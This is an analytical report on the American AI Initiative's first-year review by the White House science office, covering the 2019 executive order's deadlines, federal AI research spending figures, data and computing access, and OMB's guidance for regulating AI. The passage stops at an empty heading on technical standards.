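# The American AI Initiative: Year One Annual Report (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, February 2020)

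## What the order required and how the report answers it

The American AI Initiative is a government-wide strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump launched it on 11 February 2019 by signing *Executive Order 13859* (2019), "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order told federal agencies to favour AI in their research budgets, open up data and computing power, train workers and ease regulatory obstacles. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science staff, reviewed the initiative's first year in *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), subtitled *Year One Annual Report*. The 29-page report opens with a letter from Michael Kratsios, then US Chief Technology Officer, and his deputy, Lynne Parker. It came out on 26 February 2020, the date on the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House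 Releases American AI Initiative* (2020).

OSTP was reviewing work it had taken part in. Under the order, its director received agencies' plans for AI research spending, worked with the budget office on guidance for regulators, and helped prepare a plan for protecting American technology. Kratsios and Parker's letter reflects that involvement. In a single paragraph they claimed five "firsts", from the first government-wide count of non-defence AI research spending to the first AI regulatory document.

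The report's timeline of actions to advance the Initiative also includes some that the order cannot have caused. A White House summit in May 2018 and a budget memorandum in July 2018 both predate the order, and a Pentagon AI strategy was released in the same month as the order. Henry Kautz, a division director at the National Science Foundation, told researchers when he shared the report that many of its milestones reflected work the division supported (Kautz, in *American AI Initiative Year One Report Released*). A milestone in the report may therefore be something the order set in motion or an existing programme under a new heading, and readers can tell which only by checking the text of the order.

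### How the order works

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It can direct officials to use the powers and budgets they already have, but it cannot enlarge either, because only Congress passes laws and grants money. Section 10 of the order requires agencies to carry it out consistently with existing law and "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning the sums Congress has granted. It also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a university laboratory waiting for a dataset, or a company waiting for regulatory guidance, had no legal remedy when an office missed its deadline.

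*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) nevertheless calls the order binding law. The Stanford study searched public records for evidence that agencies had carried out the order and two related laws. Its description is fair for officials, since the president can instruct them, but for everyone outside government the order is closer to a published promise.

Most of the text consists of tasks for particular office-holders. Nine of these tasks had deadlines that ran from the day of signing:

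| Due date | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2019 (90 days) | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Ask the public which federal data and models need better access or quality |
| 12 May 2019 | OMB with the Select Committee on AI | Investigate what keeps researchers from using those data and models |
| 12 May 2019 | Select Committee on AI | Recommend education and workforce measures to the government's science education committee |
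| 11 June 2019 (120 days) | OMB | Update guidance on agencies' inventories of data and source code |
| 11 June 2019 | National security adviser with the OSTP director | Give the president a plan to protect the US advantage in AI |
| 10 August 2019 (180 days) | All agencies | Consider ways to improve the data that AI researchers most want |
| 10 August 2019 | Select Committee on AI with the General Services Administration | Report to the president on cloud computing for federally funded AI research |
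| 10 August 2019 | OMB | Issue a memorandum on regulating AI |
| 10 August 2019 | Commerce Department, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Issue a plan for federal work on technical standards |

Once OMB had issued its memorandum, agencies with regulatory powers had 180 days to submit plans for following it. Each year, agencies that fund research had to identify their priority AI programmes and estimate the spending on each within 90 days of receiving their appropriations.

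The rest of the wording is looser. Research agencies "shall consider" AI a priority, "as appropriate" to their missions, so an agency head could comply just by considering it. Many duties apply only to "implementing agencies", which the order does not list and the co-chairs of the Select Committee choose. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of that committee which agencies were on the list and got no answer. Section 9 defines AI oddly, as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", followed by examples such as core techniques, prototypes and datasets. That describes a budget category and gives officials no test for deciding whether a particular piece of software counts as AI.

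### The coordinating bodies

The order assigns coordination to the Select Committee on AI, which the White House had chartered in May 2018. The committee is part of the National Science and Technology Council, a Cabinet-level body through which presidents coordinate science policy. The committee's members are the heads of the departments and agencies that do most of the government's AI research. According to the report, they advise on research priorities, consider partnerships with industry and universities, look for federal data and computing power that researchers could use, and help develop a technical workforce.

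The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, made up of agencies' AI leaders and administrators, sits below the Select Committee. It carries out the committee's requests and maintains the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which sets common priorities for federal research. The third body, the AI R&D Interagency Working Group, consists of programme managers and technical experts and compiles the government-wide spending figures. It reports to both the machine learning subcommittee and the subcommittee that runs NITRD, the federal programme for coordinating computing research.

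OSTP described all three bodies in its chapter on research, the purpose they were created for. The order assigned two of its most contentious jobs to others. The OMB director was to write the guidance for regulators, and the national security adviser was to organise the protection plan. The Select Committee nominally coordinated the whole Initiative but led neither task.

### Six objectives, six chapters

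Section 2 of the order sets out six strategic objectives, which only partly overlap with the themes of the report's six chapters. A reader could mistake the two lists for the same one, both because they are the same length and because OSTP's introduction presents the chapter themes as the areas that the Initiative directs the government to pursue.

| Objective in the order | Chapter in the report |
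|---|---|
| Sustained investment in AI research and development | Invest in AI Research and Development |
| Access to federal data, models and computing resources | Unleash AI Resources |
| Fewer barriers to the use of AI | Remove Barriers to AI Innovation |
| Technical standards that resist attack and reflect federal priorities | Remove Barriers to AI Innovation (same chapter) |
| Training for AI researchers and users | Train an AI-Ready Workforce |
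| An action plan to protect the US advantage in AI against rivals and adversaries | No chapter |
| No separate objective | Promote an International Environment Supportive of American AI Innovation |
| No separate objective | Embrace Trustworthy AI for Government Services and Missions |

The report carries over research, data and computing, and workforce directly from the order. OSTP combined barriers and standards, which is reasonable enough, since section 6 of the order also covers both. Combining them and dropping the protection plan freed two places in the report's list.

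Of the two added chapters, the one on international engagement has much more basis in the order than the one on government use of AI. International engagement is one of the five guiding principles in section 1, and the order mentions foreign partners and international standards in several other places. The chapter on government use opens with a sentence from section 2 stating that AI will affect the missions of nearly all agencies. Beyond that, the order directs the Select Committee to lend expertise to a White House council on modernising federal technology, and includes federal workers among those who need training. It sets no deadline for any agency to adopt AI. Much of the chapter therefore describes work agencies were doing under other authority.

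The report never lists the order's deadlines, so its dates are hard to judge. OSTP counts it as progress that the White House asked the public about federal data in July 2019 and published draft regulatory principles in January 2020. The request was due by 12 May 2019, and OMB should have issued the final principles, after public comment, by 10 August 2019.

### The missing protection plan

The order emphasises protection, the subject of its sixth objective. It introduces all six objectives as serving "both promoting and protecting" American advances in AI, and section 8 deals only with protection. That section refers to a National Security Presidential Memorandum, a presidential directive on security policy, which has the same date as the order and is titled "Protecting the United States Advantage in Artificial Intelligence and Related Critical Technologies". The national security adviser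 was to organise an action plan under the memorandum and deliver it to the president within 120 days. Once the president approved it, every agency that had received the memorandum was to apply the plan to all its AI activities.

The report does not mention the plan, and it omits related words from a quotation of the order. The introduction and each chapter open with a quotation from the order, seven in all, and six of them run to the end of the sentence. The one that opens the international chapter stops after the words about opening markets for American AI industries, with a full stop and no ellipsis. In the order, the sentence continues, "while protecting our technological advantage in AI", and then refers to keeping critical AI technologies from strategic competitors and adversarial nations.

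The report still mentions protecting American technology, but only in passing. The executive summary keeps the first half of the missing clause, the introduction refers to protecting the country's technology advantage, and the quotation at the head of the chapter on barriers includes the protection of American technology. None of these passages describes what anyone did.

The Stanford study found no public trace of the plan either. The study appeared first as the Stanford HAI white paper *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), and then as the conference paper by Lawrence and colleagues.

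The memorandum on which the plan depended appears in a list of presidential directives kept by the Federation of American Scientists, a group that tracks government secrecy. The list gives the memorandum's title and date, 11 February 2019, but has "XX" instead of a number. The missing number is no reason to doubt that the memorandum exists, because the list also uses "XX" for memoranda on uranium imports and the Arctic that the White House released publicly. The order also cites the memorandum by title and date.

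There may be no trace of the plan simply because it was kept secret. *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, points out that presidents need not publish such directives in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and may classify them. Section 8 likewise allows officials to classify the action plan in full or in part. An agency could therefore have done everything the section required without leaving anything for an outside researcher to find.

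The report does not show compliance either. The order had already publicly announced the plan and its due date, so a sentence confirming delivery would probably have revealed little, but OSTP did not include one. Whether the president ever received a plan remains unknown.

### What became of the Initiative

Congress soon wrote part of the strategy into law with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2021. The Act provided for a National AI Initiative Office, which the White House set up in January 2021 to oversee the Act. According to NITRD, that office now helps to direct the research working group, and the Act also requires consistent reporting of federal spending on AI research, including spending on the National AI Research Institutes. A later president could cancel the order alone, but undoing the Act would take another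 act of Congress. Legislators still refer to the Act, as the House Science Committee (2026) did in the charter for a January hearing on the administration's current AI plan.

The order appears to still be in force. Lawrence and colleagues treated it as such when they did their searches in late 2022, almost two years into the Biden administration. The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), an expert panel that the Act created, cited the order alongside the Act in a footnote to a January 2025 draft, *Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump* (2025). Neither source formally confirms the order's status in late 2026. The question matters little now, because the order's fixed deadlines passed in 2019 and the Act covers one of its main annual duties, the reporting of research spending.

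There seems to have been no second annual report. The order calls for yearly plans and estimates from agencies but not for a public annual review, so no second report was due, and the title "Year One" was OSTP's own choice. Later accounts of federal work on AI took other forms, including NITRD's *2020–2024 Progress Report*, published in July 2024, which covers only research and development.

Kratsios returned to government in Trump's second term as director of OSTP. In July 2025 he signed the AI Action Plan, the administration's new national strategy, along with David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, who signed as national security adviser. The 2019 order had assigned the protection plan to the national security adviser and the director of OSTP. Protection has since become a more public matter. In June 2026 Trump signed a national security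 memorandum on AI which, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), directs agencies to guard the most advanced AI models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries.

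## Research money, federal data and computing power

The order's first objective was sustained investment in AI research. According to OSTP, civilian agencies' unclassified investments in AI research totalled $973.5 million in fiscal year 2020 (October 2019 to September 2020). This figure was a budget request, although Kratsios and Parker described it in their letter as the first account of government-wide non-defence "spending". It comes from the foot of a table of agencies' requests in a budget supplement that NITRD (2019) published in September 2019, before the fiscal year had begun and before Congress had decided what to grant.

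### How the figure is made

NITRD divides federal computing research into categories, eleven of them for 2020, and each agency assigns its programmes to them. In response to the order, NITRD added a category for programmes whose main subject is AI, such as general methods for machine vision or chips designed for neural networks. A programme with another main subject stays in its own category, and the agency reports how much of it is AI research. Work on robots that use machine vision, for example, counts under robotics. For 2020, the AI category came to $654.4 million and the AI research in the other ten categories to $319.1 million.

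The total excludes the Defense Department and its advanced research agency, DARPA, because, according to NITRD, their AI figures were not publicly available. Five months later, a White House fact sheet reported that the 2021 budget included $459 million for DARPA's AI research, $50 million more than in 2020. DARPA alone would have added about 40 per cent to the original total.

Agencies have a good deal of freedom in what they label as AI, which can greatly affect the spending they report. For example, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first estimated $236.7 million for the AI category in fiscal year 2019. NITRD's next supplement listed $52 million for NIH in that category for the same year, with about $135 million more spread over other categories.

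NIH's later entries appear to come from a formula. In NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), NIH counts 40 per cent of its research on large-scale data as AI in each year from 2024 to 2026. In 2020 and 2021 the share was just under 7 per cent. At the old share, the government-wide total for 2024 would be roughly $450 million lower. NIH's research may have changed that much, but a fixed share over three years suggests that NIH applied an estimate to the whole category rather than counted projects.

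The published tables also omit the programme-by-programme estimates that the order required agencies to send to the budget office and OSTP. They give only totals by agency, office and category. They show that the National Science Foundation (NSF) requested $487.6 million for AI research in 2020, half of the civilian total, but not which projects the money was for.

### The promise to double

The report came out two weeks after the president's budget for fiscal year 2021. OSTP wrote that the budget put non-defence spending on AI research "on a path to double" by fiscal year 2022. The baseline was the 2020 request of $973.5 million, which the White House rounded to $1 billion and called a benchmark. Doubling it would bring annual spending to about $1.95 billion.

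OSTP named three increases. NSF was to get over $850 million for AI, a rise of more than 70 per cent, which implies an increase of about $350 million from a base of about $500 million. The Energy Department's Office of Science was to get an extra $54 million and NIH an extra $50 million. The three increases total about $454 million, a little under half of what doubling required. That would have been a respectable first step in a two-year promise, provided that nothing else was cut.

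Other things were cut. The table below sets the first count beside NITRD's figures for the following year, in millions of dollars:

| AI research | 2020 requested | 2020 enacted | 2021 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 487.6 | 509.7 | 831.2 |
| National Institutes of Health | 202.5 | 193.9 | 176.8 |
| Energy Department, all offices | 162.4 | 171.8 | 174.4 |
| Energy Department, Office of Science only | 119.5 | 71.0 | 124.5 |
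| Agriculture Department | 4.4 | 54.9 | 129.6 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 23.8 | 27.6 | 52.7 |
| All civilian agencies | 973.5 | 1,118.3 | 1,502.5 |

The budget request supports the reported NSF increase, although the amount is somewhat below the report's $850 million. The size of the Energy Department increase depends on which 2020 figure it is measured from. OSTP's $54 million is the increase over the $71 million Congress granted the Office of Science for 2020. Measured from the $119.5 million requested for that year, which is the base for the doubling pledge, the increase was $5 million. The same budget would have cut AI research in the department's office for energy efficiency and renewables from $63.2 million to $4.3 million. AI research funding across the whole department would have risen by less than $3 million.

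NIH's AI research would have shrunk by $17 million. The promised $50 million for work on chronic disease may have fallen outside NITRD's categories, or cuts elsewhere may have outweighed it. OSTP gave no figure for the Agriculture Department, which had one of the largest increases.

The combined 2021 request was 54 per cent above the 2020 request but only 34 per cent above what Congress had granted. NITRD's budget analysis gives both percentages, but its introduction gives only the larger one.

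Much of the new money would have come from other computing research. NSF requested $321.5 million more for AI than was enacted for 2020, but only $149.4 million more for all computing research, so the part not counted as AI would have lost about $172 million, or 18 per cent. Across the government, including defence, the 2021 request for computing research was $6.5 billion, which was 18 per cent more than the 2020 request but slightly less than the $6.67 billion enacted for 2020. The administration favoured AI while seeking to shrink the overall research budget, as it had the year before. The previous year's budget would have cut basic research by 4 per cent and applied research by 10.5 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*.

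### Did spending double?

Congress roughly matched the 2021 request. The trade outlet FedScoop reported that $1.5 billion was enacted for civilian AI research that year and that the Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for fiscal year 2022, about $250 million short of the proposed doubling.

Actual spending is harder to judge because the count changed. NITRD later put AI research for fiscal year 2022 at $2,914.1 million, three times the benchmark. But GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* noted that the count had begun to include the Defense Department. NITRD's figures for 2024 include about $806 million of military research. If the military amount was similar in 2022, the civilian total was around $2.1 billion, just over the target.

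Whether the pledge was met also depends on how AI spending is labeled. The 2022 total includes $413.4 million for AI work within large-scale data research, the category in which NIH's share jumped, up from $85.5 million in 2020. Without that increase, the civilian estimate drops to about $1.8 billion and misses the target. Reported spending therefore probably met the pledge, under a different president, but it is much less clear that the amount of AI research doubled.

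The total kept growing for a while. The tables in NITRD's 2026 supplement add up to about $3.9 billion for 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion for 2025, including defence. For 2026 the second Trump administration requested $2.8 billion, a third less than the 2025 estimate. The request would have cut NSF's AI research funding from $890 million to $517 million, within $10 million of what Congress gave it in 2020.

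NITRD said the figures were lower across computing research because agencies were looking for savings and because actual spending in priority areas tends to exceed what presidents request. The second reason has some support, since Congress exceeded the 2020 request for AI. But that reason does not explain why the 2021 request was a third above the previous year's enacted sum and the 2026 request a third below. NITRD published the supplement in May 2026, a year after the budget went to Congress, and cautioned that final spending might differ from the request.

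### What the money was for

OSTP wrote that the Federal Government "cannot — and should not — be the primary driver" of American innovation and should use private investment wherever possible. It supported public funding for AI research that companies are unlikely to do, either because the research has no near-term market or because it matters to one agency or to society at large but promises no profit. OSTP also argued that today's machine learning grew out of research the government had funded decades earlier.

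OSTP held that the quality and impact of research matter perhaps more than the total amount spent. Its evidence was a progress report of November 2019, which collects examples of agencies' work by research strategy and by sector. The examples include methods for explaining an AI system's outputs and for testing its behaviour, DARPA's work on systems that need less training data, and an Energy Department project to detect cyber-attacks on the power grid. These fit the argument reasonably well, but OSTP offered no measure of quality or impact, and the argument provides no basis for deciding how much to spend.

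The National AI R&D Strategic Plan was supposed to guide the choice of projects. OSTP counted the June 2019 update of the plan among the Initiative's achievements, although the administration had begun the revision in August 2018, six months before the order, and the order does not mention the plan. The Select Committee asked the public for comments and agencies for a review. It then kept all seven strategies of the Obama administration's 2016 plan:

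- long-term investment in AI research
- methods for people and AI to work together
- ethical, legal and social implications
- safety and security
- shared datasets and test environments
- standards and benchmarks for measuring AI
- the needs of the research workforce

The update added an eighth heading, on partnerships between the government and universities, companies and international allies. The plan sets no research agenda for any agency and assigns no money. Agencies follow their own missions and budgets, as long as the overall portfolio is consistent with the plan. The eight headings are so broad that almost any AI project would fit under one of them. The Biden administration revised the plan again in 2023, and in April 2025 the second Trump administration asked for public comments on a new one.

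The National AI Research Institutes are the most concrete part of the research chapter. NSF leads the institutes, which bring together universities, companies and agencies around a theme, such as trustworthy AI, to do research and train researchers. In 2019, NITRD described their purpose as basic research, applications in fields such as farming and medicine, workforce development and advanced computing infrastructure. OSTP said the 2021 budget would pay for several more, with the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Transportation and Veterans Affairs as partners. Most of the Agriculture Department's large increase in that budget was for the institutes and related research and training.

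The institutes outlasted the administration that started them, and Congress wrote them into the 2020 Act. According to NITRD, agencies put $118.5 million into them in fiscal year 2023, less than 4 per cent of federal spending on AI research. The enacted sum for 2024 fell to $69 million, mostly because the Agriculture Department's contribution dropped from $40 million to $8 million. The budget tables in the 2026 supplement have no separate line for the institutes.

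### Opening federal data

Government agencies hold weather records, health data, satellite images and much else that could train or test AI systems. The order directed every agency to look for data and models that outside researchers could use, and to start by fixing the ones those researchers most wanted. To find out which those were, OMB published a request for comments on 10 July 2019, two months late, and received 28 replies. Privacy was the largest barrier respondents named.

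Twenty-eight responses are few for a question addressed to a whole research community, and OSTP did not mention the number. It listed the obstacles at length: poor formats, uneven quality, data that researchers cannot find, uncertain origins, privacy, security and intellectual property. It said little about results, only that "many efforts" were under way. Its one example was a joint research project between NSF and the Federal Highway Administration on privacy techniques that "would enable" remote access to a dataset from a highway research programme. The chapter does not name any dataset that the Initiative had already opened.

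The example illustrates the most important barrier, which was privacy. A record of how identifiable people drive is both valuable to researchers and sensitive because it shows how individuals behave, and deleting names may not be enough to protect the drivers. The order required agencies to involve their privacy officials and to consider the risk that datasets harmless on their own could become revealing when combined. It provided no new money for this work, and asked agencies only to identify what resources they would need.

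OMB was even later with its guidance on inventories, the catalogues in which agencies list their data and source code. The guidance mattered because researchers cannot request a dataset without knowing it exists. It was still not final in late 2022, when Lawrence and colleagues did their searches. In its report, OSTP says the Initiative directs agencies to improve their inventories, but it does not mention the overdue guidance.

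OMB's memorandum M-25-05, issued in January 2025, comes closest to filling the gap. It explains how agencies should compile and publish inventories of their data under an open-data law that Congress passed just before the order. This provides much of what the order called for on data, though more than five years late and under different authority. But the memorandum covers open data in general, while the order also called for better inventories of source code and was specifically meant to support AI research.

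### Supercomputers and the cloud

Training a large AI model takes more computing power than most university departments can buy. The executive order directed six departments and agencies that control supercomputers, among them Energy, Defense and NSF, to give AI projects priority for time on those machines. They could use time that managers hold in reserve or award at their discretion, or "any other appropriate mechanisms". The order set no deadline or target for this and did not require them to report on it.

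The report doesn't show whether AI researchers got more time on federal supercomputers. OSTP stated that agencies "are prioritizing" AI and gave one example, a partnership in which the Energy Department made its largest supercomputers available to the National Cancer Institute. It didn't give the hours allocated, the number of projects or a comparison with the year before. Any of these would have been more informative than the example, because scientists were already competing for the same machines and more time for AI means less for other research.

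The order's other approach was cloud computing, which researchers rent from companies by the hour. OSTP pointed to two schemes. NSF had funded an organisation, CloudBank, to help academic computer scientists get access to commercial providers, and NIH was working with such providers through its STRIDES initiative to make biomedical data easier to use. Both schemes address the problem that a university may have a grant that covers cloud computing but lack the contracts, training or cost controls to use it.

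The order required the cloud report to be submitted to the president by August 2019. OSTP's annual report, published six months later, says only that agencies "are exploring" the obstacles. The Select Committee published its recommendations in November 2020, 15 months after the deadline. The order did not require publication, so the president may have received them earlier, but nothing in OSTP's account suggests it.

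In the 2020 Act, Congress created a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing, data and software for researchers without a rich sponsor. NSF opened a pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, including technology companies that donated computing time. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a lasting organisation to run the resource.

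The second Trump administration has also started a larger program in the Energy Department, the Genesis Mission. Trump's order launching it, signed on 24 November 2025, directs the department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific datasets and use them to train AI models for research. The mission combines data and computing under one department, whereas the 2019 order treated them as separate tasks for many agencies.

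The 2026 budget request, issued six months before the Genesis Mission, already favored the Energy Department. It would have cut Energy's funding for high-capability computing infrastructure, a NITRD category that covers research supercomputers and the software that runs on them, from $772 million to $745 million. NSF's funding in the same category, on which many university researchers depend, would have fallen from $207 million to $40 million.

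## Guidance for regulators and technical standards

The order's third objective, fewer barriers to the use of AI, depended mainly on a memorandum from OMB, which reviews agencies' regulations, and on the plans that regulators owed 180 days later. OMB published a draft of the memorandum through its *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020), dated 13 January, five months after the final text was due. Only this draft existed when OSTP published its report six weeks later. Kratsios and Parker counted it among their five firsts as "the first-ever AI regulatory document", but it only advised agencies on what to consider before writing their own rules and did not regulate any company.

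OMB issued the final memorandum, M-21-06, on 17 November 2020, about 15 months late and two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election. Had OMB met its deadline, agencies' plans would have been due on 6 February 2020, before OSTP's report came out. Instead they were due on 17 May 2021, four months into the Biden administration. The law firm Wiley noted at the time, in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*, that the planning would fall to new leaders.

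### Three goals and ten principles

According to OSTP, the draft had three goals. Agencies were to engage the public and base decisions on scientific evidence. They were to limit "regulatory overreach" by weighing risks, costs and benefits before considering a rule. They were also to promote trustworthy AI by considering fairness, transparency, safety and security.

The draft does not use that grouping. OMB's then acting director, Russell Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, set out ten principles, and he kept all ten headings in the final text:

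| Principle | What an agency should do |
|---|---|
| Public trust | Promote reliable AI and address risks to privacy, rights and safety |
| Public participation | Let the public contribute at every stage of making a rule |
| Scientific integrity and information quality | Rely on sound evidence and explain why a rule is needed |
| Risk assessment and management | Decide which risks are acceptable, without trying to remove them all |
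| Benefits and costs | Compare AI with whatever it would replace, including who gains and who loses |
| Flexibility | Set performance requirements and avoid prescribing technical designs |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Consider whether AI would increase or reduce unlawful discrimination |
| Disclosure and transparency | Consider whether people need to know that AI is in use, after checking existing rules |
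| Safety and security | Encourage safe design and guard against attack and misuse |
| Interagency coordination | Share experience and keep policies consistent |

OSTP used "must" for all three goals. The draft was less even-handed. Vought wrote that agencies "must" avoid actions that needlessly hamper innovation and an excessively precautionary approach, but he used only "should" in his principles on fairness, transparency and safety.

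In the final version, Vought now required agencies to give the public ample opportunity to participate and to post their plans online. But he also made new rules harder to justify by requiring agencies to show a clear public need for them. If an AI application lowered a risk that would otherwise exist, regulations "presumably should permit" it. The memorandum does not discuss the comments OMB received, so it is unclear from the text alone which changes, if any, responded to criticism.

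Both versions cover only AI used outside the federal government and focus on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to do specialised tasks. The draft also excluded "general" AI, which it called more theoretical and described as including systems that work across many fields at or above human level. Vought dropped this exclusion from the final text but kept the focus on narrow AI, so the memorandum offers little specific guidance on the general-purpose models that companies now sell.

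### What a regulator has to weigh

OSTP explained that an old regulation can become an unintended barrier. For example, a safety rule that assumes every car has a human driver may block a driverless design even if the design is safe. Medical software that keeps learning after approval presents a harder problem, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device on evidence about a particular version, and the software may behave differently after learning from new patients. In April 2019 the FDA proposed a framework that would let such software change with experience while the agency made sure it remained safe and effective.

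Under M-21-06, a regulator facing this problem first defines it and checks whether existing federal, state or local rules, or action by companies, already deal with it. The regulator then compares the software's types of error, and its overall benefits and costs, with those of the method it would replace, such as a doctor reading the same scan unaided. Software that missed fewer tumours in total would still do badly on fairness if it missed more of them in one group of patients.

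An agency should regulate more strictly when the risk is higher. For a low-risk application, disclosure or consumer education may be enough. For a high-risk one, the agency should consider the effect on individuals, the need for back-up systems, and how anyone would detect and correct a failure. It should also estimate the costs and benefits of each alternative, in money where possible. Given the preference for performance requirements, a rule for software that keeps changing would preferably set a minimum level of accuracy rather than ban all changes.

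The agency may also decide against a rule. Vought listed four alternatives: guidance for a particular industry, pilot programmes that waive existing rules, voluntary standards, and voluntary frameworks for managing risk. A drone programme that Trump launched in October 2017 had already used waivers to let states and local governments carry out operations that aviation rules had prohibited.

OSTP cited the drone programme and the FDA's April 2018 approval of the first AI device for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as examples of regulatory progress. Both came before the executive order. The FDA's framework for software that changes came after the order, but nine months before OMB published its draft guidance. These agencies were already adapting their rules under their own powers.

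### The argument about "imagined harms"

OSTP wrote that it was "not prudent for regulatory agencies to regulate against imagined harms". It argued that leaving AI unused can also cause harm. If fear of a possible harm keeps a diagnostic device out of clinics, some patients lose their sight unnecessarily, though nobody records this as a harm caused by regulation. Existing laws also apply to AI even without new rules. For example, an employer may not discriminate in hiring, whether or not software sorts the applications. OSTP wanted regulators to review their existing rules and update them where AI made it necessary.

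This is a good argument against rules that have no evidence behind them. But "imagined" can describe a well-founded prediction as easily as a guess, since in both cases the harm has not happened yet. The FDA, one of OSTP's examples of good practice, assesses the safety of many medical devices before they reach patients. A regulator that waits to see a severe or hard-to-reverse harm before acting has to accept that harm at least once.

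Regulators also need information to tell real dangers from imaginary ones, and Lawrence and colleagues point out that AI developers know far more about their systems than officials do. Requiring evidence before regulation therefore favors the companies that hold the evidence, unless agencies can collect it.

The final memorandum partly meets these objections. Vought kept the warning against precaution but added that narrowly tailored, evidence-based rules aimed at "specific and identifiable risks" could help American companies compete. Both versions accept that some risk comes from what nobody yet knows. They also include the risk that an AI system may pursue its defined goals in ways people did not intend. Vought treated this as a matter for risk assessment, and in the final text he conceded that some kinds of AI may place new demands on existing methods.

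Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, a commentary published in December 2020, praised the final guidance as reasoned and its scope as reasonable. Despite the concessions, it still found "real causes for concern" about the guidance's long-term effect on AI regulation.

### The agency AI plans

OMB gave agencies a template with five headings: statutes that authorise them to regulate AI specifically, information they collect about private companies' AI, AI applications within their powers, existing barriers, and planned regulatory action. Lawrence and colleagues looked for plans from 41 agencies and found five, or 12 per cent. They summarised the contents, which the table below gives as counts:

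| Agency | Statutes | Information collections | AI applications | Barriers | Planned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 11 | 32 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Veterans Affairs | 0 | 0 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 0 | 0 | 0 within its powers | 0 | 0 |
| Agency for International Development | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Department of Energy (2021) wrote "None" under every heading. In August, three months after the deadline, its web notice, *M-21-06* (2021), likewise stated that the department "has no information in response" to the memorandum.

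The Energy Department's answer about statutes may have been accurate, since the template asked for laws authorising rules "specifically" on AI and few laws fitted that description. The Health Department interpreted the question more broadly and listed 11 statutes, two of which do not mention AI directly. A one-word answer is harder to justify under other headings. OMB wanted agencies to draw on consultation with outside groups for the entries on applications and barriers, and it is unclear from the answer "None" whether the Energy Department consulted anyone.

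The Health Department's plan suggests what other agencies could have produced. Seven of the 12 applications it listed were private-sector products under the department's authority, including an algorithm for treating wrist fractures. The barriers it listed included data held in separate systems, intellectual property and worries about medical privacy law. Lawrence and colleagues attributed the detail to work the department had already done on an AI strategy and on the FDA's plans for medical devices. The plan may therefore reflect existing thinking more than new thinking prompted by the memorandum.

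At Veterans Affairs, all three barriers were laws that protect privacy. The order had called for fewer barriers and continued protection of privacy, but here the two aims conflicted. M-21-06 directed agencies to weigh such interests but could not change the laws.

Four of the five agencies reported collecting no information about private companies' AI, which is a serious weakness in a policy of asking regulators to act on evidence.

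The agencies that published nothing included the Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development. Transportation is the most surprising, because OSTP had cited that department's work on automated vehicles and drones as an example of regulatory progress. The Energy Department may have written "None" because it had no AI to regulate, but Transportation clearly did, so that cannot explain why it published nothing.

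A later review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used a different method and found a similar pattern. Of the 23 large civilian agencies it examined, ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, twelve had met only some, and one was exempt. GAO recommended that the twelve complete the requirements they had missed. These requirements included planning for regulatory powers over AI and listing the agencies' own AI uses, so the totals do not show how many agencies lacked regulatory plans.

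### How much of the order agencies carried out

Lawrence and colleagues examined the regulatory plans as part of a wider check. They divided the order into 23 instructions, looked for public evidence on each in October and November 2022, and marked each instruction as implemented, not implemented or unknown. Something delivered late still counted as implemented.

The paper confirmed that nine of the 23 instructions, or 39 per cent, had been implemented. These comprised five of the 11 tasks with deadlines and four of the ten continuing duties, but neither of the two one-off tasks without a deadline. The status of 13 was unknown, and only one, the requirement for agency AI plans, was marked as not implemented. The "implemented" and "not implemented" headings are swapped in the paper's summary table, so a reader could conclude that 39 per cent of the instructions had not been implemented.

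The study's many unknowns limit what it can prove, because an agency may have done the work without publishing anything, and many of the instructions did not require publication. The study is therefore stronger evidence of poor transparency than of inaction. It is also inconsistent in places. The methods appendix cites the order's national security memorandum as an example of something not implemented, while the detailed table lists the related tasks as unknown.

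Some of the study's scoring favoured the government. It counted the duty to give AI researchers priority on supercomputers as implemented, apparently because a federal website listed six computing resources for them, although the list does not show who got time on the machines. The study also gave every instruction equal weight, so a request for public comments counted as much as the guidance for all regulators. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledged this and published their line-by-line results so that others could weigh the items differently.

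The figure for agency plans is also uncertain, because the order did not list its implementing agencies. Lawrence and colleagues had to compile their own list, made up of Cabinet-level bodies, independent regulators and the Agency for International Development. It included OMB, OSTP and the Federal Maritime Commission. Some of these bodies probably owed no plan, so the true failure rate may be below 88 per cent, though Transportation and Homeland Security would still count as failures on a shorter list.

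Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They also acknowledged that agencies may take a policy less seriously when they doubt it will last. That explanation fits the plans well, because OMB requested them after the president had lost re-election and they were due under his successor. OMB's 15-month delay probably harmed the policy beyond the lost time, because it pushed the deadline into the next administration.

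### Technical standards

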